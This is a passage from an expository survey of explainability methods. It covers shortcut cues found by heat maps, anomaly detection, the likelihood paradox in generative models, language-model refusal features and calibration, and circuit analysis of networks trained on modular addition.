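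f(x) = Σ αᵢ ⟨Φ(x), Φ(xᵢ)⟩ + θ.

Here αᵢ is the weight of training image xᵢ and θ is a constant. A new X-ray scores higher if its text makes it resemble positive training images. Heat maps also showed that the classifier counted annotations in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. The GitHub negatives had different annotations from the hospital's negatives, which would explain why the classifier often misclassified them.

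This explanation is plausible, but Kauffmann and colleagues offered it for a failure they could already see in the accuracy figures. They don't report erasing the annotations to see whether the false positives disappeared, and they don't report a fix for this classifier.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did intervene on the annotations, using supervised networks trained on X-rays from the same two sources. They swapped the laterality markers, which label the left or right side of the body, between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. Adding a marker typical of positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This makes it more likely that annotations caused the PubMedCLIP classifier's errors,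 although the experiment tested different networks.

### Would the maps highlight text anyway?

Printed text is conspicuous, and some heat maps highlight conspicuous things regardless of what the network has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. For the first group, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a watermark. For the second, half of each had one, and for the third, none did. The researchers then applied five heat-map methods, including two versions of relevance propagation, to watermarked test images. In all three groups, the methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance. Between the first two groups, whether the watermark helped distinguish dogs from cats in training explained at most 3% of the variation in the watermarked area's relative importance.

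These maps may be right to highlight the watermark in the third group, because an unfamiliar mark can still affect a network's output, and these networks did perform slightly worse when watermarks appeared. But the first group depended on the watermark much more, and its performance fell sharply once the watermark no longer went with the label. The maps barely reflected this difference. When the researchers reversed the numbers that stand for dark and bright, some methods also changed the watermark's importance from high to low, although the pictures were the same. Clark and colleagues didn't test BiLRP, but it combines relevance propagation maps and may share their weaknesses.

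Kauffmann and colleagues provide better evidence for BiLRP in an experiment that compared three general-purpose networks on the same two photographs. Both photographs showed garbage trucks and had a text logo in one corner. For CLIP, the network from which PubMedCLIP derives, BiLRP attributed the similarity between the photographs to the logo. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to match two altered versions of the same photograph, it highlighted the truck. If BiLRP only picked out conspicuous text, it should have highlighted the logo for all three.

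They then added a similar logo to every test photograph in a set with eight kinds of truck:

| Network behind the classifier | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy with added logo |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Only CLIP's accuracy fell substantially, as the explanations had suggested. With the logo present, the CLIP classifier answered "garbage truck" in 55% of its errors, compared with less than 15% for the other classifiers.

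To repair CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps (grids of activations inside the network) that responded most strongly to text. Removing five restored accuracy on the photographs with logos to 85.0% without lowering it on the originals. Removing 20 lowered accuracy on both sets to 81.2%. BiLRP had shown that text mattered but not which feature maps detected it, so the researchers had to find those separately. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), which studies chest X-ray classifiers, likewise criticizes heat maps in general for not identifying the component that caused the output.

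The evidence from photographs of fish is weaker. BiLRP showed that all three unsupervised networks matched photographs using the people holding the fish. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only photographs with people and rebalanced the classes, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6%. But its accuracy was just as low, 78.4%, on photographs without people, so the people may not explain the drop. The result for Barlow Twins is more convincing because its accuracy was 75.6% on photographs with people and 81.1% on those without.

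Kauffmann and colleagues trace these cues to the way the networks learn. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture helps it do that whether or not the text helps identify a truck. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn partly by matching different crops of one photograph, and a person in the middle is often enough to match them. More data of the same kind therefore wouldn't necessarily remove the problem.

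### Splitting an anomaly score into frequencies

The second case is factory inspection. Defects are rare and varied, so inspection systems often learn only from images of good parts and flag whatever differs from them. The detector in this experiment, D2Neighbors, compares a new image x with the normal training images uⱼ, pixel by pixel:

o(x) = softminⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖².

The soft minimum gives the nearest training images the most weight. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system reports a defect.

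Kauffmann and colleagues tested D2Neighbors on a public collection of product photographs and kept the five categories where it did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Its average F1 score was 0.92 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged parts that are defective with the share of defective parts that are flagged. Heat maps attributed most of the anomaly score to the defects, but a noticeable part to the background.

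To find out what mattered in the background, the researchers added a "virtual layer" in front of the detector. This layer rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns and converts it back. The two conversions cancel out, so the detector's outputs don't change, but the score can now be divided among frequencies as well as pixels. Low-frequency patterns vary gradually across the image, while high-frequency ones contain the fine detail.

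An image with two pixels shows how this works. If the new image is (8, 6) and the only normal example is (5, 5), the differences are 3 and 1, and the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. The image has two patterns: the brightness that the pixels share, and the contrast between them. The shared part contributes (3 + 1)²/2 = 8 and the contrast contributes (3 − 1)²/2 = 2. The full division is:

| | Shared brightness (low frequency) | Contrast (high frequency) | Total |
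|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Second pixel | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The rows and columns both divide the same score correctly, but the columns were more informative for D2Neighbors. True defects appeared mostly in the middle frequencies. The high frequencies contained the edge of the bottle, the print on the capsule, specks on the pill, the grain of the wood and individual toothbrush bristles, none of which is normally a defect.

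Kauffmann and Ruff's team had already explained in 2020 why such detectors behave this way. When images have thousands of pixels, a new image is nearly the same distance from every training image, so a detector that compares it with its neighbours in effect measures its distance from the average image. Wood grain differs from the average in every photograph, so it adds to this distance however many photographs the detector has. In their experiment, one such detector scored 94.7 out of 100 at detecting defective wood, but the similarity between its explanations and the marked defects was only about 32 out of 100.

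### A failure that the explanation anticipated

Kauffmann and colleagues suspected from the frequency explanation that the detector would fail if the fine detail changed, so they switched to another method of shrinking the photographs before inspection. The original method kept individual pixels and discarded the rest, which leaves a lot of grain. The new one added antialiasing, which smooths the transitions between pixels. Most people would consider the smoother images better.

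The average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. In the two-pixel example, smoothing turns (8, 6) into (7, 7), which lowers the squared distance from 10 to 8. If the threshold is 9, the detector no longer flags the part. The actual detector failed in the same way, because smoothing lowered the anomaly scores while the threshold stayed the same.

The size of the drop in F1 depended on the distance formula. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares gives more weight to small differences across the whole image, and F1 fell further, from 0.93 to 0.74. Raising differences to the fourth power gives more weight to the largest ones, and F1 fell less, from 0.91 to 0.83.

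To fix this, the researchers blurred all images before both training and inspection. D2Neighbors then had an F1 score of 0.94 with the original shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one. Changing the shrinking method had also lowered the score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector based on a neural network, from 0.92 to 0.85. With the blur, PatchCore scored 0.97 with the original method and 0.96 with the new one.

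This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a heat map that looks sensible. The explanation implied that a particular change would cause trouble, and it did when the researchers made it. If D2Neighbors had hardly used the high frequencies, removing them should have made little difference. The blur is a second intervention on the same frequencies, and its effect also fits the explanation.

The test was not very demanding, though, because D2Neighbors adds up differences between pixels, and an engineer could have guessed from its formula that smoothing would change the scores. The explanation gave reason to expect a drop in performance, but no estimate of its size. Kauffmann and colleagues also analyzed frequencies only for D2Neighbors, so PatchCore's drop shows that other detectors have a similar weakness but doesn't test an explanation of PatchCore.

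### Cues that the explanations could miss

A successful prediction about one cue doesn't show that the explanation has found every cue. BiLRP links patches of two images, so it is good at finding a printed label but poorly suited to cues spread over the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes such cues in COVIDx, another public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, where sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images. An explanation that reported only the text would be correct but incomplete, and removing the text would leave these other cues in place.

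The frequency layer has a similar limit, since it can only describe cues as combinations of its fixed wave patterns. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) let the user choose the patterns instead, such as pen strokes for handwritten digits or typical waveforms for heart recordings, in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*. Their method, DictXAI, rewrites the input as a sum of a few of these patterns plus a remainder, so the model's output doesn't change. It then scores each pattern.

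The researchers tested DictXAI by adding a watermark to every training image of the digit 6. They removed the patterns that overlapped most with the watermark and then trained new networks, which came within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained on clean images. But they had given DictXAI the watermark's location, so the experiment shows only that it can separate a known cue from the digit, and doesn't test whether it would reveal an unknown one.

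Testing a model at another hospital doesn't reliably expose false cues either. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Some of the remaining performance may also have come from false cues, such as patient positioning, which differed between positive and negative X-rays in both data sets.

### True of the model but not of the disease

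An explanation can be faithful to an accurate model and still be wrong about the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this is possible even if the model is perfectly reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens in the world, and the explanation is perfectly faithful. A model can be reliable, and its explanation faithful, even if the model reaches its predictions by a different process from the one that produces the outcomes.

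The heat maps that DeGrave and colleagues used highlighted the laterality markers in the same way as shadows on the lungs. Researchers could tell that the markers were a false cue only because they knew where the X-rays came from and what radiologists look for. Factory inspection also requires background knowledge, because fine detail matters if it is a hairline crack but not if it is wood grain.

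Next, Oh and Jin suppose that a false cue accompanies the disease in every group of patients available for testing. If sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones, a model that detects the disease and a model that detects the position make identical predictions. Testing more of these patients won't tell the two models apart. An X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but someone has to know enough about the disease and the X-rays to arrange that case or create it by editing an image.

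In their last hypothetical case, which involves no false cue, a biological process adds two quantities and then doubles the sum, while a model doubles each quantity and then adds the results. The two agree on every input, since 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b. A perfectly faithful explanation would be that the model doubles first, which is true of the model but false of the process.

One reply is to build knowledge of the real process into the model so that it has to follow the same steps. Oh and Jin agree that a faithful explanation could then describe the process, but the knowledge would have come from the model's designer. That knowledge would also cover only the steps the designer specified, and the model could still carry out each one differently from the real process.

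The argument applies to scientists who hope to learn about a disease from a model that predicts it, not to people who use explanations to debug a model. An inspector who asks why a detector missed a scratch wants to know about the detector. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis to scientists, if it fits with other knowledge or can be tested. A radiologist who learns that an accurate model uses a faint pattern in the lower lungs has a reason to investigate the pattern, but would need evidence from patients to conclude that it is part of the disease.

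## Models that do not recognise unfamiliar data

K-means put the point (100, −200) in a cluster although it was far from both centroids. A density model, which estimates how likely an input is, seems like a natural remedy because it could screen the inputs to another model. For example, it could keep NIST's bird classifier from naming a species for a picture of an apple. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point x with p(x) ≤ τ, where p is the density of normal data and τ is a threshold.

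*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that this screening can fail badly when the density model is a neural network trained on images.

### House numbers that scored higher than the training data

They trained a network called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then used it to calculate the likelihood of photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They repeated the experiment with pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

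| Training data | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. The house-number images took about 1.07 fewer bits per value than the CIFAR-10 images, which adds up to about 3,300 fewer bits per image. Images of a single colour took even fewer, at 0.589 bits per value.

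PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder also gave the same result. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow networks didn't help. The effect occurred in only one direction, since a Glow network trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

### Why high likelihood is not familiarity

The likelihood of an image is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume. A region with a very high density can still contain almost no probability if its volume is tiny.

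In a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, each coordinate is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density at a point x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so the density is highest at the centre. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1, which is about 3,072. Samples therefore lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away, and their log density is about 3,072/2 = 1,536 lower than at the centre. The distance typically varies by less than one unit from sample to sample, so in practice no sample comes near the centre.

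Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect it came from a different coin.

A distribution's typical set is the region where its samples fall. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed that images of house numbers lie in a dense region outside the typical set of a model trained on CIFAR-10. This fits the observation that such a model never generates pictures that look like house numbers, even though it assigns house numbers high likelihood.

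Even a model that fits its training data perfectly can give other data a higher average likelihood. Suppose a model of a single number has mean 0 and variance 4, exactly like its training data. Its log density is a constant minus x²/8, so the training data average 4/8 = 0.5 below the constant. New data with mean 0 and variance 1 average only 0.125 below it. The 2018 paper found much the same relation between the real data sets. The house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they "sit inside" it. Making images greyer, which reduces the variance, raised their likelihood.

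Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that covers the general case. If P is the distribution of the training data, Q that of the unfamiliar data and m the model, then

E_P[log m] − E_Q[log m] = KL(Q‖m) − KL(P‖m) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL measures the mismatch between two distributions, and H is entropy, which measures how varied a distribution is. On average, likelihood separates the data in the right direction only if the total is positive. In the example with one number, the model fits perfectly, so KL(P‖m) is 0. KL(Q‖m) is 0.318, but the new data's lower entropy contributes −0.693, so the total is −0.375.

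### Simple images and neighbouring pixels

A more concrete explanation for images is that the models assign higher likelihood to simpler ones. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compressed images from a dozen data sets with ordinary compressors such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's compressed size and its log-likelihood was below −0.9. When they averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose at each step. Checking file size would therefore have detected unfamiliar images about as accurately as the neural network did.

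In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the networks' internal workings to find the cause. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers that should look like random noise and can convert it back. Many of its layers use some of the pixels to predict the others, and accurate predictions raise the likelihood. Neighbouring pixels in an image usually have similar colours, whatever it shows, so a layer trained on clothing also predicts handwritten digits well. The flow's architecture makes it easy to learn to rely on this similarity, and training does not penalise it. The researchers could explicitly train flows to give one data set a high likelihood and another a low one, which shows that the flows had the capacity to tell the two apart.

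These explanations are largely compatible. The one-number example shows that raw likelihood may not identify unfamiliar data even when the model fits better. But typicality doesn't fully explain the failure either, because a Glow network trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same range of likelihoods as new faces. Those images were typical by that measure and still unfamiliar. Kirichenko and colleagues' account covers this case, since a network that mostly registers local colour patterns has little basis for distinguishing a face from a truck.

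### How well the remedies work

The typicality test compares a batch's average negative log-likelihood with the average for the training data and flags a large difference in either direction. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are all familiar or all unfamiliar.

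Serrà and colleagues instead correct each image's score for its complexity:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. Suppose a photograph of a horse takes 3.5 bits under the model and 5 after compression, and a house number takes 2.4 and 3. Their scores are −1.5 and −0.6, so the house number is now the more suspicious of the two.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) compared these remedies on a modern flow and added a new one, SITN. SITN converts the image into noise and checks whether the resulting 3,072 numbers look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic tests the shape of their distribution and another tests for repeating patterns. The table gives the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and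 1 is perfect.

| Method | CIFAR-10 model, house numbers | CIFAR-10 model, faces | Face model, CIFAR-10 | Face model, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.728 | 0.179 |
| Typicality, single images | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Complexity correction | 0.782 | 0.615 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| SITN | 0.946 | 0.671 | 0.910 | 0.986 |

Eight years later, likelihood still ranks the images the wrong way round in about nine out of ten comparisons. The two older remedies mostly fix the case that made the problem famous, but on the model trained on faces, the complexity correction did worse than raw likelihood. SITN does much better, though its score of 0.671 for faces is weak. It also flags familiar images with large plain backgrounds as unfamiliar, because the flow doesn't turn these backgrounds into proper noise.

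Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, measured the likelihood of features from another network instead of pixels, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The average score over four unfamiliar data sets was 0.932 with features from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabeled images, and 0.638 with features from MAE, another network trained without labels. Even with DINOv2, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted about 32% of the unfamiliar ones, and 63% of those in the hardest data set.

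Kim and Yoon's results show more directly that their remedy's ability to detect unfamiliar images comes from a separate pretrained network, not from the flow. They add random noise to each image before measuring its likelihood, and they add more if the separate network's output indicates that the image is unlike the training data. The noise lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images, as intended, but the method worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise. Since the method worked without the image, a low likelihood would be poor evidence that the flow had detected anything unusual about the image.

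### Maps that are unreliable in places

Two-dimensional maps of data can mislead even about the data used to make them. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP take points with dozens or hundreds of features and arrange them on a plane, trying to keep similar points close together. A flat map cannot preserve all the original distances, and neither method shows where it has stretched or squeezed them. An analyst may therefore mistake a gap on the map for a real division between two groups of patients.

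Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, present a method that estimates this distortion at each point, along with the features that most affect the point's position. For a point x at map position y, FADEx finds the nearest neighbours xₗ in the original data and fits a matrix J so that

yₗ − y ≈ J(xₗ − x),

with the closest neighbours counting most. J describes how small differences in the data become distances on the map. The distortion score is the largest factor by which J stretches any direction. Suppose there are only two features, and J multiplies differences in the first by 3 and in the second by 0.5. The score is then 3, which warns the analyst that the map exaggerates differences around this point.

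To test the score, Meneses and colleagues compared it with a standard measure, the ratio of average distances on the map to average distances in the data. The correlation between the two was 0.70 to 0.92 on the four data sets with at most 34 features, and 0.37 to 0.78 on the three with at least 166. The explanation is thus least dependable for data with many features, which most need a map.

The score can also miss squeezing. If J multiplied differences in one feature by 1 and differences in another by 0.1, the score would be 1, the value for no distortion, even though the map had shrunk differences in the second feature tenfold. A score far above 1 is therefore a good reason to distrust part of a map, but a score near 1 doesn't show that the part is free of distortion.

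### Familiar names in a language model

A language model can decline a question in words, which makes the limits of its knowledge easier to observe. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how this happens in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a network affect one another and the output. A feature here is a pattern of activation that responds to something recognisable, such as a famous name.

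They found that the model declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active and pushes the model towards declining. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball" because the familiar-name features suppress the refusal. For Michael Batkin, an invented name, those features stay inactive and the model declines. When the researchers activated them for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

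The mechanism also fails without any tampering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal. The familiar-name features respond to the person in the question even when the model cannot answer it, much as likelihood responds to the simplicity of an image whether or not it shows a house number.

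The Batkin intervention is good evidence that these features affect refusal, although the study covers one model and a handful of prompts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Changing these features could make a model refuse questions about well-known people and films or invent facts about unknown ones.

### Calibration and abstention

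A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that a language model can be very well calibrated and then become less so with further training. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after the training that made it an assistant.

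Even a calibrated model has to abstain at the right times, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing never costs anything. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a stated confidence threshold. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

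p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

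More capable models are not always better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions they should not have answered outright, for instance because a key fact was missing or a premise was false. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures don't measure the best models of late 2026, but they are evidence that reasoning can improve while abstention gets worse.

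### Whether an explanation can state its own limits

An explanation can have knowledge limits of its own, and some methods produce a number that could be used to warn users about them. LIME's loss, for example, is high when its linear model fits badly. FADEx could supply a similar number. In a separate test, Meneses and colleagues fitted J to 70% of a point's neighbours and checked whether it predicted the direction of the other 30% on the map. Accuracy depended on the data, the mapping method and the number of neighbours. FADEx doesn't report this accuracy with each explanation, but it could, so that analysts would know which distortion scores to ignore.

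Bomatter and colleagues prove that someone with a sample of familiar images can set SITN's threshold to guarantee a chosen rate of false alarms, such as 5%. No similar guarantee exists for the share of unfamiliar images that SITN misses, because that share depends on what those images look like. Similarly, an explanation's error rate may be accurate for the inputs on which someone has tested it but not for an unfamiliar input, and the user may have no reliable way to tell that the input is unfamiliar.

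## Circuits: parts of a network proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Heat maps and surrogates describe how the output depends on the input, whereas a circuit is meant to describe the steps in between. Research on circuits relies on interventions inside the network. For example, researchers made Claude 3.5 Haiku name a sport for Michael Batkin by changing the network's activations without changing the question.

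In a language model, the parts are usually attention heads, which move information between word positions, and MLP blocks, which are layers of units that process each position separately. Every part reads from a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its result to that list, so any part can affect any later one.

### Replacing and ablating activations

The basic tool is activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model. Suppose a model completes "When Ann and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to" with "Ann", and a researcher measures how strongly it prefers "Ann" to "Ben":

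1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence, and the researcher stores every activation. The preference for "Ann" is, say, +3.
2. In the corrupt run, the model reads an altered sentence in which Ann gives the drink, and the preference is −3.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the altered sentence again, but the researcher replaces one head's activation with the stored one from the clean run. If the preference rises from −3 to +1, this head carries much of the information about who gave the drink.

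Putting a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether a part is enough to restore the behaviour. Putting a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the part.

Ablation neutralises a part by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, and this choice can reverse the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 units in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. But replacing the selected units' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model depended on them, but they probably carried no information about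 any particular city.

A program called ACDC finds a whole circuit by going through the network's connections one by one and removing those that barely affect the output when patched. Faster methods estimate the effects of patching from gradients. The researcher then ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the circuit still produces the behaviour. Many studies make this test too easy by keeping every outgoing connection of the selected parts, even those outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

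### An algorithm for modular addition

The best case for circuits comes from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

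According to their analysis, the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or one o'clock. The network represents angles by their sines and cosines, which it can combine using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. For each possible answer c, it then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

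Here w is 2πk/113, where the frequency k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps are almost a full turn of 113. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99. The network adds the scores for the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score 1.4.

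To test this account, Nanda and colleagues took the 433 of 512 MLP units that the formulas fitted well and replaced their activations with the formulas' values. Accuracy was unchanged, and the loss increased by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions in the MLP's activations that correspond to the five sines and cosines made the network do worse than random guessing.

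The explanation also has a small gap. Removing everything except the algorithm lowered the loss, so the network must be doing something else as well.

The explanation also helped with a puzzle about training. Such networks first memorise the training pairs, then thousands of steps later suddenly start to answer new ones correctly. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit formed gradually, between about steps 1,400 and 9,400, before the sudden improvement.

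### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks may use a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59. In one version, they fixed the attention so that it weighted both inputs equally. They concluded that this version doesn't add angles. Instead, it averages the two points on the circle and uses the direction of the midpoint from the centre. They called this the "pizza" algorithm and the earlier one the "clock". The pizza's score for an answer c is

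|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first gets smaller as the inputs move apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that pairs it can't distinguish at one frequency can be distinguished at another. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its output scores and the clock formula about 75%.

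McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these are two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure. In this procedure, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates. For example, frequency 14 barely separates the correct answer from one that is wrong by 8. The network then picks the candidate that the sets have in common.

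In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training. They studied trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, analysing all the units with the same frequency together. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, the values entering these units formed a flat disc, which is what adding or averaging two points on a circle produces. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation.

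Researchers still agree about the circles, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls "a robust empirical regularity" across such studies, but they disagree about how the network gets from the circles to the answer. Nanda and colleagues' ablations were strong evidence for the frequencies and the form of the output, but they didn't settle this middle step, even though anyone can run the network on every possible input.

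### Attribution graphs for large language models

Researchers can't feasibly work out a large language model by hand this way, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Attribution graphs, the method behind the Batkin result, therefore start with a replacement model, which swaps the units for features trained to imitate the outputs of the MLP blocks. These features are similar to those in sparse autoencoders, and only a few are active at a time so that people can label each one.

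Because the imitation is imperfect, the researchers add error terms for each prompt, equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement then produces the same output as the original model for that prompt, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. The graph shows the largest contributions.

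Suppose a graph shows a "Texas" feature receiving an input of 10, with 6 from a "Dallas" feature, 2 from a "state" feature and 2 from error terms. A reader can understand where 8 of the 10 came from, but nobody knows what the error terms represent. They make the sum correct, so the graph will always match the model's output exactly, and the match isn't evidence that the graph is complete. The graph also doesn't explain why the attention patterns are as they are.

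*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even for those, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A replacement model can also reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original, so interventions on the original model, such as activating the familiar-name features for Batkin, are an important check.

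### Two circuits for "A or B"

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out from incompatible alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of a circuit that is not identifiable. A model copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to A and to B. It outputs 1 if at least one of A and B is 1, so its output always equals X.

To test a circuit, a researcher sets everything outside it to 0. In the last two columns of this table, the researcher also forces one part to 1 while the input is 0. Forcing a part outside the circuit has no effect.

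| Circuit | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B doesn't change the model, so only a criterion that treats them differently could break the tie.

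Ablating one part at a time in the full model is even more misleading. If a researcher sets A to 0, B still produces the answer, and vice versa, so each part looks unnecessary even though removing both destroys the behaviour.

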